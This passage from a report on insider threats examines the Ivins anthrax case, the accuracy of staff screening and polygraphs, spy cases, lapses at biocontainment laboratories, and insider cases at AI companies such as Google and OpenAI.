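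The September 2004 clearance is harder to excuse, because a clearance investigator can ask questions as well as search databases. By then Ivins had been on psychiatric medication for four years, the Army had looked into his unauthorized swabbing, and the FBI had known of his former colleague's warning for more than two years. On September 8, he admitted to the FBI for the first time that some of the spores in RMR-1029 were his own. He had previously said only that they came from an Army facility in Utah. It is unclear how much of this the clearance officials knew. The Army did not require periodic reinvestigations until 2009, the year after his death.

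Ivins then kept his access for three more years while the FBI traced the spores to his flask, RMR-1029. Investigators had indications by the spring of 2005 that the flask was the source, and firm results by early 2007. Such suspicion can be grounds for revoking access, but the FBI was watching Ivins covertly until the fall of 2007, and doing so would have alerted him. The Army restricted his access after the search of his house, when he already knew he was under suspicion. It barred him only from the Ames strain, and he kept access to other laboratories for another four months.

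### The Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel

In July 2009 Royce Lamberth, chief judge of the federal district court in Washington, authorized a panel to study Ivins's mental health and draw lessons for preventing future attacks, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Amerithrax Case* (2011). The Justice Department had requested the panel. Saathoff, a psychiatrist at the University of Virginia, chaired it. He chose the other eight members: five psychiatrists, a physician specializing in toxicology and two American Red Cross officials (*Los Angeles Times*, quoted in Valtin, *Psychologizing Bruce Ivins*, 2011).

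The panel members had the FBI's entire investigative file, including notes from hundreds of interviews, along with Ivins's e-mails and documents from the institute and the Red Cross. They also read his psychiatric records, which went back to 1978. The Justice Department could get those records only after his death, with a judge's order, although in 1980 he had given the government permission to read them. The panel finished in August 2010 and released a 285-page report in March 2011 with the most sensitive medical details removed.

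The panel concluded that Ivins's history in 1980 would have disqualified him from a Secret-level clearance, and therefore from working with anthrax, if anyone had known about it. Ivins left important facts out of his own reports, and clinicians also held back significant information. The background investigators did not pursue inconsistencies in what he wrote, request his medical records, follow up when clinicians gave incomplete answers, or speak to the psychiatrist he had named. *Mar. 25,* (Lake, 2012), a blog discussion of the case, reproduces many of the panel's findings.

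Ivins had signed several waivers, so the panel did not blame privacy law, but it thought some clinicians may have believed the law prevented them from speaking. Many of those who treated him before 2001 did not know he had a clearance, and they would have advised against it if anyone had asked. The psychiatrist who treated him from 2000 to 2008, however, still held that he should have full access to agents such as anthrax, even after recommending that he be hospitalized against his will.

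The panel also blamed supervisors and colleagues. Many of them saw Ivins deteriorate in his last months at the institute, including a black eye from a drunken fall, but did not report it. Saathoff thinks this was because they had known him for decades and could not imagine him as the mailer. He adds that Ivins showed his anger to a few people and hid it from the rest, so his colleagues may have had less to report than the panel's file suggests.

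At one point Ivins needed a doctor's letter to return to the containment laboratories. According to Saathoff, he went to his own doctor, who had prescribed him sedatives, and more or less told the doctor what to write, and the doctor wrote it. A doctor who wants to keep a patient's trust is in a poor position to tell him he can't go back to work.

In response to these failures, the panel recommended that employees consent to the release of their complete medical records as a condition of access. Reviewers would read all the records when someone first joined a reliability program. Later reviews would cover the previous five years, or the whole period since the last full review if that was longer, and would include interviews with the clinicians who supplied the records. Clinicians who had never treated the person and who had training in high-security work would judge fitness for duty. The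 panel also recommended that background investigators learn to recognize and pursue signs of mental illness. Section 11(f) requires none of this of civilian laboratories.

The panel did not describe a typical bioterrorist, and no member believed that such a profile exists, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012). The panel's recommendations are about finding and following up facts about a particular person, rather than comparing that person with a type.

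### Could the Army have prevented the attack?

According to KUNC's *Army Could Have Prevented Anthrax Attacks* (2011), the panel wrote that the attacks "could have been anticipated — and prevented". Saying they could have been prevented is a stronger claim than saying they could have been anticipated.

Assuming Ivins carried out the attack, an investigator could have prevented it without foreseeing it, by calling the psychiatrist named on the form and reading her notes. If the notes were as serious as the panel believed, the Army would have refused the clearance, and Ivins would have spent his career elsewhere. The main weakness of this argument is that the public cannot check it, because the published report leaves out the facts that would have disqualified him. Readers have to trust the panel's judgment of how officials in 1980 would have reacted.

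Anticipating the attack would have been harder. The panel started with a man the FBI had already named and searched his life for signs, many of which mean little without knowing the outcome. Many employees get upset about a reassignment, take antidepressants or work late. Hatfill, who was innocent, also looked alarming once investigators and journalists began to collect facts about him. A fairer test would have been to give the panel the files of fifty scientists from the institute, with names removed, and ask it to pick out the dangerous one. Nobody did this, and the panel would probably have flagged some harmless people too.

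A check closer to the attack might also have failed. If the Army had reviewed Ivins in the summer of 2001 and written to his psychiatrist, the reply might well have been reassuring, because the same psychiatrist later supported full access for a patient he or she wanted to hospitalize. An independent examination or a call to the therapist who had quit would have had a better chance of flagging him.

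The panel's composition also weakens some of its conclusions. Saathoff, who chaired the panel and picked its other members, had advised the FBI during the investigation. The emptywheel blog post *New Standard for Justice* (2011) objected that the panel began work at the suggestion of a consultant to the investigation, after Ivins had died and could no longer answer. The panel replied in its report that its other members were independent and had never treated or known Ivins or worked on the case. That is a fair defense of those members but not of Saathoff. Valtin found it odd that the panel included Red Cross officials, since Ivins had been a Red Cross volunteer and the organization appeared in the story.

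According to Saathoff, the judge did not ask the panel whether Ivins was guilty, because investigators had "already determined" it. The panel's report still argued his guilt at length. A commenter in Lake's thread counted more than eleven pages on Ivins and the crime in the executive summary, and about one and a quarter on security. The panel members read a file that the FBI had assembled, and nobody on Ivins's side had a chance to challenge it.

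These objections matter a great deal for the panel's account of Ivins's motives, which it listed as revenge, personal validation, saving his career, and loss. They matter much less for what happened in 1980, because the signed waiver and the fact that nobody made the phone call do not depend on who chaired the panel.

According to *Final Report on Independent Amerithrax Review* (Reynolds, 2011), the panel also wrote that only Ivins's involuntary commitment in July 2008 prevented a mass shooting. The threat was serious, since agents searching his house found a bulletproof vest and hundreds of rounds of ammunition. But "only" is too strong, because Ivins was free again for two days before his final overdose and attacked nobody.

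### The dispute over his guilt

The Department of Justice concluded that Ivins acted alone. Its case starts with RMR-1029, a flask of spores that he made and controlled and that nobody at the institute could legitimately use without his knowledge. He was one of few people with the skill to make spores so pure, he was alone in the laboratory on the nights before each mailing, and he had no good alibi. He also gave the FBI questionable samples of the batch in 2002. The department argues that he had a motive, because his vaccine program was in trouble before the attacks and revived after them. Investigators say they ruled out everyone else who had access.

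No physical evidence shows that Ivins was at the mailbox. Fibers from the envelopes matched nothing that agents collected in their searches. Investigators compared the letters with 1,014 sets of copies made on photocopiers in or near laboratories that had the strain, and found no match. The only human DNA on the Leahy envelope came from an FBI technician.

In February 2011, a National Research Council committee published a review of the FBI's science. Physics Today's *Scientific evidence insufficient against Ivins in anthrax case, says independent review panel* (2011) reports that the committee found the scientific evidence alone was not enough to prove that Ivins was the mailer. The mailed spores were consistent with those in his flask, but the committee did not consider the link definitive, according to CBS News.

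The committee also pointed out that the powder did not come straight from the flask. Someone would have had to take spores from RMR-1029, grow more and purify them, according to a passage that emptywheel quotes. The Justice Department agrees. This means more people could have been responsible, since a thief would have needed only a small sample and could have taken it earlier. Investigators counted 131 people with access to the containment suites in Ivins's building since 1997, and 246 in another building that received portions of the batch, with some overlap. Ivins's log failed to account for about 220 milliliters before the mailings, although investigators say they traced where the batch went. The committee also saw no scientific basis for estimating how much time or skill the powder took to make, and the case against Ivins depends on both.

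The committee didn't clear him either. The FBI had not asked it to judge the handwriting, the fibers, the e-mails or any of the behavioral evidence, so it did not consider whether the whole case was convincing. The behavioral panel did consider the whole case, and found it persuasive. *Psychiatrists agree* (2011), a *New York Times* report carried by the Bend Bulletin, suggested that the panel's review might be the closest substitute for a trial. It was a poor substitute because, unlike a trial, it had no defense. Saathoff himself told an audience in 2023 that it is important for lawyers to cross-examine experts in court.

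The circumstantial evidence makes Ivins a strong suspect, but several of the facts against him have innocent explanations that a defense lawyer would have raised at trial. For example, Ivins said he did the swabbing because he was worried about how colleagues were handling the Daschle letter, and a later survey did find live Ames anthrax in two places in the building, one of them his office. The department reads this as evidence that he was cleaning up after himself, but a careless laboratory could produce the same result.

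Saathoff also says that Ivins sought treatment for an infected hand on October 15, 2001, outside the institute's medical system, and that the infection was anthrax of the skin, which would be damning if true. One antibiotic failed and another, doxycycline, worked. But doxycycline also cures many ordinary skin infections, so Ivins's recovery doesn't confirm the diagnosis.

### What would still be true if he were innocent

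Even if Ivins was innocent, he had severe psychiatric problems and a history of burglary and harassment, and he worked alone with a lethal pathogen while his employers knew almost none of this. The government got his consent to read his records but never used it, and it asked for his psychiatrist's name but did not call her. Employers need to use the consent forms and references they collect, because otherwise the paperwork only gives a false impression that someone has checked.

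A second person in Ivins's laboratory on those September nights would either have stopped him or, if he was innocent, given him an alibi. His two technicians could not even describe the flask, so nobody else could say what he had or hadn't done with it. A commercial laboratory in the Midwest had received some of the same batch, but nobody there was ever alone with it during working hours. On the four nights when people stayed late, there were always two of them in the suite. Investigators could rule out all 42 people who had entered.

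Ivins recorded only some withdrawals from the flask, and an arithmetic mistake in his records made 100 milliliters appear to be missing. Exact records could have made a theft easier to detect and would have given an honest scientist evidence to show the FBI.

Warnings also have to reach someone who can act on them. The therapists knew about threats, but many did not know that their patient handled anthrax. The former colleague told the FBI about the harassment, but the FBI did not control his clearance. His friends at work knew he was frightened of his own thoughts. None of them knew all of this, and no one at the institute was responsible for collecting it.

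The panel's solution was to open up medical records. But if scientists know that their employer will read everything they tell a therapist, some will hold things back or stop going. Ivins himself chose to see a psychiatrist in 2000 and wrote to a friend that he was at least getting help. A commenter in Lake's thread made a similar objection to opening the records. An independent examiner who reads the records and gives the employer only a yes or a no would reduce the problem without removing it.

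Warning signs from after November 2007 deserve less weight than earlier ones, because by then Ivins knew that the FBI suspected him. In June 2008 he told a witness that his lawyers had warned him to expect an indictment and possibly the death penalty. Some innocent people would also drink heavily and make threats under that pressure. His behavior was still a good reason to keep him out of a laboratory, since an employer has to decide whether someone is safe now, regardless of the cause.

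The table below estimates which of today's tools would have brought each warning sign to someone who could remove Ivins's access. It assumes the laboratory applies them conscientiously. The medical column also assumes that an independent examiner reads complete records, which civilian laboratories are not required to arrange. "Door records" includes the special permission needed to work outside normal hours, which would have forced Ivins to explain his night work in advance.

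| Warning sign | FBI check | Employer's background check | Self-reporting and peer reporting | Independent medical review | Door records and two-person rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric history before 1980 | No | Possibly, if the employer calls the psychiatrist | Possibly, if he discloses it | Probably | No |
| Burglaries and harassment, 1970s and 1980s | No, without a conviction | Possibly, if the employer finds the former colleague | No | Possibly, if he told a clinician | No |
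| Paranoid thoughts and fears that he might kill, 1999–2001 | No | No, he already had the job | Possibly, through friends at work | Probably | No |
| Long nights alone, August–October 2001 | No | No | Possibly | No | Probably |
| Unrecorded withdrawals from the flask | No | No | No | No | Possibly, if a second person signs the log |
| Unauthorized swabbing, 2001 and 2002 | No | No | Probably; managers did learn of it | No | Possibly |
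| Former colleague's warning, early 2002 | Possibly, if investigators pass it on | Possibly, at a reinvestigation | No, she worked elsewhere | No | No |
| Drinking and unreported accident, 2008 | No | No | Probably | Probably | Probably, for the accident |
| Threats to kill coworkers, July 2008 | Possibly, if the hospital stay counts as a commitment | No | Possibly | Probably | No |

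## How well can screening pick out a dangerous insider?

The panel that studied Ivins already knew whom to examine, but an employer who screens staff has to find the few dangerous people among thousands. How well a check does this depends on how accurate it is and on how rare dangerous insiders are.

### Why most flagged people are harmless

In this invented example, an employer screens 5,000 staff, of whom 5 are dangerous insiders. The base rate, the share of screened people who are dangerous insiders, is therefore 0.1%. The check flags 80% of dangerous people (its catch rate) and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else (its false positive rate).

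The check flags 4 of the 5 dangerous people and about 250 of the 4,995 harmless ones. It classifies about 95% of the staff correctly, but only about 1.6% of the people it flags are dangerous.

The general formula, known as Bayes' rule, is:

share of flagged people who are dangerous = (c × b) / (c × b + f × (1 − b))

In this formula, c is the catch rate, b is the base rate and f is the false positive rate. With the numbers above, the formula gives 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.04995), or about 0.016.

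If the check caught all five dangerous people, the share of flagged people who are dangerous would rise only to 2%. Cutting the false positive rate to 1% would help more, because the check would then flag about 54 people and the share would rise to about 7%. For half of the flagged people to be dangerous, the check could wrongly flag only 4 of the 4,995 harmless staff. The share depends just as much on how many employees are dangerous, which is a guess. With one dangerous person instead of five, only about 0.3% of flagged people would be dangerous.

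A flagged employee still has about a 1 in 63 chance of being dangerous, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the check. That is a good reason to ask questions. One investigator spending a day on each of the 254 flagged people would need about a year.

A screening flag is a poor reason to dismiss anyone. An employer who dismissed everyone flagged would remove four of the five dangerous people, along with 250 harmless ones.

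The inquiry has to bring in new facts, or it only repeats the check. If the investigator were exactly as accurate as the check and made mistakes independently of it, about 16 people would remain under suspicion, of whom 3, or about 20%, would be dangerous. In practice the mistakes would overlap. Someone who seems evasive in one interview will probably seem evasive in the next, and an investigator who knows about the flag will tend to look for reasons to confirm it. Each extra stage also gives a dangerous person another chance to pass.

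In the example, the employer excludes about 62 harmless people for each dangerous one. Excluding everyone who is flagged is therefore better than doing nothing if one dangerous insider would do more than 62 times the damage of a wrongful exclusion. That could be true of an engineered virus, as Culp argued in criticizing the panels that rejected intrusive screening. But an employer can also suspend a flagged person's access for a week or two while someone looks into the case, which gives much of the same protection and does much less damage to people who turn out to be harmless.

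### The polygraph review

Researchers have tried many times to measure the polygraph's accuracy, which is unusual for a screening tool. The machine records physical reactions such as heart rate during questioning, and an examiner infers from the recordings whether the person is lying. The Energy Department used polygraphs to screen staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories, which led the National Research Council to review the evidence in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003).

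The review used a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, including 10 spies. An examiner can set the threshold for failing low to catch most spies, or high to spare innocent people. The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures.

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent people who fail | Innocent people who pass | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
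| Set to catch about 80% of spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 | 0.5% |
| Set to limit false positives | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 | 4.9% |

At the high threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. A test that passed everyone would be right 99.9% of the time. At the low threshold, about 200 innocent people fail for each spy who does. The committee called the choice between these thresholds "unacceptable" and concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for the department to rely on it for screening.

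These figures make the polygraph look better than the evidence supports, because they assume an accuracy index of 0.90. That means a 90% chance that the test would rate a randomly chosen liar as more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person. A coin toss would score 0.5. The National Research Council plotted 52 sets of laboratory results against curves for 0.81 and 0.91, so 0.90 is near the upper curve. Nearly all the evidence came from tests about a specific event, typically a mock crime, in which volunteers had little to lose. In screening, the examiner has to ask vague questions, such as whether the person has ever revealed secrets, and an honest person may not be sure of the answer. The committee found only one field study directly relevant to screening job applicants, and it was flawed.

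The studies also mostly tested people who had not been trained to beat a polygraph. A spy working for a capable state may have had such training, which the committee thought could seriously undermine polygraph screening. Polygraphs could therefore be least accurate for the recruited insiders whom an employer most wants to catch.

The committee did think polygraphs have some uses. People who believe the test works may confess, avoid breaking rules or decide not to apply. This effect would occur even if the machine were useless. But managers may also believe in the test and relax other precautions.

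Doctors also screen for uncommon conditions with imperfect tests, but they can usually follow up with a more accurate one. No such test exists for spying, so the committee advised agencies to treat a failed polygraph only as a reason for a detailed investigation, never as grounds for action against an employee. It saw good theoretical reasons to combine several checks, but found no serious research on doing so.

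There is much less evidence on the interviews, reference calls and credit checks that laboratories use for suitability assessments. They may be better or worse than the polygraph, but without error rates, nobody can fill in the table for them.

### Cleared insiders whom the checks missed

Three American spy cases show what screening missed in practice. Official reviews examined each one after the arrest.

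Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 until the FBI arrested him in 1994. His betrayal led to the execution of at least ten people who had been spying for the United States. He passed CIA polygraphs in 1986 and 1991. According to the Senate intelligence committee's 1994 review, his heavy drinking and careless handling of secrets were well known at work. In 1989 he paid $540,000 in cash for a house, on a salary of under $70,000. That year, a colleague who had known him in Mexico told the CIA's counterintelligence staff that he was living far beyond his means. Ames said the money came from his wife's family in Colombia, and the agency took years to check his story.

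Ana Montes had agreed to help Cuba before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, so she was the kind of planted candidate that screening is supposed to catch. She became the agency's leading analyst on Cuba. She acted out of opposition to American policy in Latin America and took almost no money, so a review of her finances would have found nothing. She passed a polygraph in 1994. A colleague's suspicion eventually led to her identification. He reported her in 1996, and a security officer interviewed her but found too little to pursue. Four years later, the officer learned that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent, remembered the interview and connected the two. The colleague's report was weak evidence until the officer could combine it with independent information.

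Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 to 2001. According to the Justice Department inspector general's 2003 review, the FBI never gave him a polygraph and reinvestigated his background only once in 25 years. In 1990, his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, raised concerns with a supervisor about cash in Hanssen's house.

While Hanssen was still at work, the FBI wrongly suspected Brian Kelley, a CIA officer, of being the spy. Kelley passed a polygraph, and when an undercover agent posing as a Russian contact offered to help him escape, he reported the approach to the CIA. Investigators took both as signs of a skilled spy, and the CIA put him on leave for more than a year. An inquiry, like a test, can accuse an innocent person if investigators count no result in the suspect's favor.

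Both of the guilty people who took the polygraph passed it, and so did Kelley. We can learn little about its average accuracy from these cases, because spies who are screened out at the start never become famous. But the cases do show that a pass should not end an inquiry when there is other evidence. In all three cases, someone close to the spy had noticed something and told the authorities years before the arrest.

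### What colleagues notice, and whether they report it

Studies of insider cases usually find warning signs. In 2005, the US Secret Service and the CERT program at Carnegie Mellon University published a study of 49 cases in which insiders sabotaged computer systems. Most of the saboteurs wanted revenge after something went wrong at work, such as a dismissal or a dispute with a manager. About four in five had behaved in worrying ways beforehand, and someone at work had nearly always noticed.

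Such studies include only the guilty, so they measure something like the catch rate but not the false positives. Many harmless employees also quarrel with managers, arrive late or drink too much. If 80% of dangerous insiders and 10% of other staff showed such signs in a given year, about 504 people in the invented company of 5,000 would show them, and only 4 of those (0.8%) would be dangerous. Worrying behavior would then be a weaker signal than the imaginary check.

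In a 2015 article for the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers described a "critical path" on which a person with an existing vulnerability comes under stress, starts to behave in worrying ways, and then meets a poor response from the employer. Looking for several of these together would flag fewer harmless people than looking for any one of them. But their account draws on known cases, so it doesn't show how many people follow the same path and never do anything wrong. The last step is the most practical, because an employer can improve its own response without predicting anything about the person.

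Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, who study nuclear security, drew lessons from past failures in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). They warn organizations against assuming that serious insider problems happen only elsewhere, that background checks will solve the problem, or that someone will read the warning signs properly. They also say that insiders can conspire with each other, that staff often ignore security rules, and that disgruntlement matters. They advise using several kinds of protection and planning for prevention to fail.

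Nidal Hasan, the Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009, is a much-discussed example of misread warning signs. An instructor and a colleague had each called him a "ticking time bomb", and a Senate committee used the phrase as the title of its 2011 report, *A Ticking Time Bomb*. Fellow students had complained about his statements defending violent extremism, but his written evaluations left out these concerns and praised him, and the Army promoted him. When an investigator on an FBI-led task force looked into e-mails between Hasan and a radical cleric, he checked the evaluations, found them reassuring and did not investigate further.

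Bunn and Sagan chose cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases cannot show how often ordinary programs succeed. Their lessons are still useful as a list of mistakes organizations have made. Several of these mistakes, such as supervisors writing flattering evaluations to avoid trouble, would be easy to correct.

In a 2003 study for the Defense Department's personnel security research center, Suzanne Wood and Joanne Marshall-Mies found that supervisors and coworkers were willing to report conduct with an obvious connection to security, such as taking secret documents home. They were reluctant to report a colleague's drinking, debts or marital trouble, because they saw no clear connection and feared ruining a career. The center later drew up a short list of behaviors that staff should always report. A short list makes the duty clearer and reduces false positives, but it would have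 left out much of what people knew about Ivins before his death and Ames before his arrest.

### What the 2014 report could show

The rule that created Tier 1 took effect while universities were still asking how to comply. In August 2013 the American Association for the Advancement of Science, two associations of research universities and the FBI brought together scientists, administrators and security specialists to compare programs. *Bridging Science and Security for Biological Research* (Berger, Roderick and colleagues, 2014) summarizes the discussion. The FBI paid for the meeting, and participants spoke on condition that nobody would attribute their remarks to them.

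The report has one short section on whether the programs work. It calls measuring success "extremely challenging" and suggests possible metrics, without giving results for any of them. The number of prevented incidents would be the most meaningful metric, but nobody can count attacks that would otherwise have happened. The number of staff doing restricted research and the continued interest of managers measure activity. More reports of problems could mean that staff trust the system more, that conduct has got worse, or that people are using reports to settle scores.

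Participants' comments on psychological testing were mostly discouraging. Researchers had not tied specific psychological disorders, apart from certain personality disorders, to a specific type of threat. Nobody knew how common the disorders were among laboratory staff, so finding one was little evidence of a threat. Ronald Schouten, a psychiatrist who had also served on the panel that reviewed Ivins's records, told the meeting that testing for disorders would be "minimally effective and maximally intrusive". The Ivins panel's call to open medical records is consistent with this view, because a record can contain a specific fact, such as a threat to kill, whereas a test for disorders produces a diagnosis that many harmless people share.

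Hiring officials said they had learned a lot by asking about gaps in an applicant's education or work history, and by noticing which questions the applicant asked. Former employers often gave guarded references, especially for applicants from abroad, because they feared being sued. The participants strongly discouraged using social media in hiring, partly because the groups people list there may not reflect their intentions.

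They disagreed about whether past scientific misconduct predicts security risk. A researcher who takes money to add a false affiliation to a paper might also sell a sample, but Berger and colleagues called for studies to test this. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity had seen value in looking at past conduct at work, though it considered spotting malevolent intent "if not impossible, at least extremely difficult".

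The report concludes that vetting and continued assessment are necessary, but that they are expensive and reduce employees' trust. The first conclusion is a judgment about risk, since the report does not compare laboratories with strong programs to those with weak ones. It also warns that the traits that worry a security officer may also make a scientist creative, and that a badly designed program could turn scientists into security risks.

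Employers could do more to measure how often screening flags harmless staff. Because nearly everyone is harmless, the share of staff a check flags is almost the same as its false positive rate, so any employer that keeps records can estimate that rate. The share of dangerous insiders a check catches is much harder to estimate, because that requires testing the check on known dangerous insiders. Employers therefore have little idea how many of them screening catches.

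Peer reporting is easier to test. According to the report, companies outside the defense sector stage mock interviews to teach staff how competitors extract information. A company could measure its reporting rate by sending someone to make a suspicious request of fifty employees and counting how many report it within a week. That would test only one kind of warning, and staff might resent it.

### The record of select agent laboratories since 2012

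No publicly known attack since 2012 has involved an approved person using an agent from a registered American laboratory. This is weak evidence that the Tier 1 checks work, because such attacks were very rare before the checks existed.

The absence of attacks from 2013 to 2024 is weak evidence that the new checks work. As a rough calculation, suppose that 8,902 people, the 2024 total, had approval to handle select agents in each of those twelve years. That would be about 107,000 person-years without an attack. A statistical rule of thumb is that when something has not happened in n trials, its true rate is probably below 3/n, which here is about one attack per 36,000 person-years. If the true rate without the new checks were one per 100,000 person-years, there would still be about a 34% chance of seeing no attacks in that period.

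The lack of known thefts is even weaker evidence of how well screening works than the lack of attacks is, because the theft of a drop of culture may never be discovered.

The most relevant incident since 2012 took place at the Integrated Research Facility in Frederick, Maryland, a civilian National Institutes of Health (NIH) laboratory that studies Ebola and other deadly viruses on the Army's Fort Detrick base. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya said publicly in May 2025 that a personal dispute with a coworker had led a contractor to deliberately cut a hole in a biocontainment suit, which protects researchers from the pathogens they handle. OncoDaily's *Jay Bhattacharya Halts NIH Lab Operations Over Biocontainment Breach* (2025) reproduces his statement.

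His statement confirms that an insider's misconduct led to the shutdown, although other details are less certain. An unnamed health department official told Fox News that the two people were researchers in a romantic relationship, and that the laboratory had fired the one who damaged the equipment. The NIH spoke more vaguely of "personnel issues involving contract staff", according to Baltimore Fishbowl, a local news site. The site also reports that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told a Senate committee that the FBI was investigating and that the contractor involved may have been exposed to Ebola.

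A March 2026 letter from three Maryland members of Congress (Office of Senator Chris Van Hollen, 2026) dates the incident to March 10, 2025. The laboratory stopped research seven weeks later, on April 29. Bhattacharya said he did not learn of the incident until weeks after it happened, and the official who spoke to Fox News blamed the facility's director for not reporting it promptly. The department put the director on leave. In their letter, the members of Congress were still asking what the FBI had found, when the stand-down had officially ended, and what had become of the 168 people who worked at the facility.

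Anyone with access to the Ebola virus in that laboratory had to pass both the FBI check and the suitability assessment for Tier 1 agents. The public accounts do not establish whether the contractor had passed them. If so, screening cleared someone who went on to endanger a colleague. The quarrel may well have begun after hiring, so monitoring had a better chance than screening of detecting the danger. Somebody evidently found out about the suit, but the warning took weeks to reach the person who could close the laboratory.

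Bhattacharya also said that an investigation had found a pattern of lax safety going back to the previous administration. He has published no findings that would let outsiders judge this claim, and he had a political reason to blame his predecessors. The health department told Fox News of an earlier incident in November that may support him, but did not describe it.

Other failures have little to do with anyone's character. The military's stricter reliability program did not prevent biosafety lapses at the Army institute where Ivins had worked. The CDC found the lapses in 2019, and research on dangerous pathogens there stopped (Williams, *CDC Shuts Down Army Lab's Disease Research*). An Army spokesperson said that no pathogens had turned up outside authorized areas. The laboratory resumed full operations in March 2020 (Roll Call, *Partial safety ban lifted at Army bio lab, lawmakers say*,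 2020).

A criminal case from 2026 is harder to interpret. Federal prosecutors charged Vincent Munster, who led a virus research section at the NIH's Rocky Mountain Laboratories in Montana, and Claude Kwe, a research fellow there. They allege that the two conspired to smuggle biological samples from the Republic of Congo and lied to officers about what was in their luggage. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Letter to Director Bhattacharya* (2026) says officers stopped them at Detroit's airport on January 25, 2026, and a search turned up 113 vials. By June, the FBI had tested 20 of them and found deactivated mpox virus in 17, chickenpox virus in one and human DNA in two.

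Both men face charges, but no court has convicted them, and claims of a cover-up by federal officials remain unverified (Dowd, *Hamilton lab at center of scrutiny*, 2026). Some scientists see the prosecutions as political. KFF Health News reports that the Trump administration has stepped up arrests and public condemnation of federal scientists who study viruses (*American scientists see prosecutions as part of federal campaign against them*, 2026).

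Even if the allegations are true, the researchers may only have been cutting corners on import rules, since deactivated virus cannot cause an infection and the committee says the men's intentions are unclear. The committee asked the NIH whether it had earlier signs that either man might carry samples into the country without authorization. The answer would show whether colleagues had noticed something and, if so, whether they had told anyone.

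## What have insiders at AI companies done so far?

The best-documented insider case at an AI company ended in a conviction for stealing design documents from Google. Other cases, which courts have not settled, involve a hidden recorder at OpenAI and files that employees allegedly took to new jobs. No public case involves an employee stealing the weights of a frontier model.

### The Google engineer

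Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, his job gave him access to confidential information about the data centers where Google trains large AI models.

Ding copied files to a personal account on Google's cloud service from May 21, 2022, to May 2, 2023. The 2024 indictment says he pasted text from Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. The files described Google's custom AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer.

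By about June 2022 he was also discussing a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, and in 2023 he founded his own company there, Zhisuan. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, one of Zhisuan's documents mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that he told Google about neither company and that, while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern scanned his badge several times so that he would seem to be in the office.

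Google came close to finding the theft in early December 2023. According to the indictment, the company noticed the engineer uploading more files from China and questioned him. He said he wanted evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. That month he downloaded the earlier files to his personal computer and resigned. Google then learned that he had appeared at a Beijing conference as Zhisuan's chief executive, according to Mugglehead's *Engineer charged with stealing Google's AI secrets for China, arrested in California*. The company searched his network history and found the rest only after that, about nineteen months after the first upload. The FBI searched his home in January 2024, and a grand jury indicted him that March on four counts of trade secret theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested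 for Theft*.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing secrets to benefit a foreign government. The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) quotes an FBI official who called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He ruled that the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Ding applied to a state-sponsored talent program in Shanghai and wrote that he would help China build computing infrastructure, but only in late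 2023, months after the uploads in question.

Ding's convictions for trade secret theft stand, but reports that he stole to benefit China rest on the part of the verdict that the judge rejected. On September 1 Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than twelve months in prison, well above the standard range of zero to six months, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

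### The recorder at OpenAI

Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on October 9, 2026. He is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken conversations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The maximum sentence is five years. He has pleaded not guilty and has not been convicted.

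Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, joined OpenAI in July 2025. He earned $385,000 a year and received a $2.2 million equity grant when he joined, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. He was not authorized to attend meetings in the executive conference room where staff found the recorder on September 30. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into a television's USB port about two days earlier, according to the criminal complaint as described in ANI's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device*.

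OpenAI then placed a camera in the room. On October 5, prosecutors say, it filmed Alfozan coming in and looking behind the television. Security staff searched a bag he had left elsewhere in the building that day and found his identification and a similar recorder. He was arrested three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh with his family on a one-way ticket.

The complaint also describes preparation from mid-August to mid-September. Alfozan allegedly asked an internal AI tool where outside partners usually met OpenAI staff and which meetings were taking place in a particular room. Someone also used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask how to build a recorder and encrypt its storage card.

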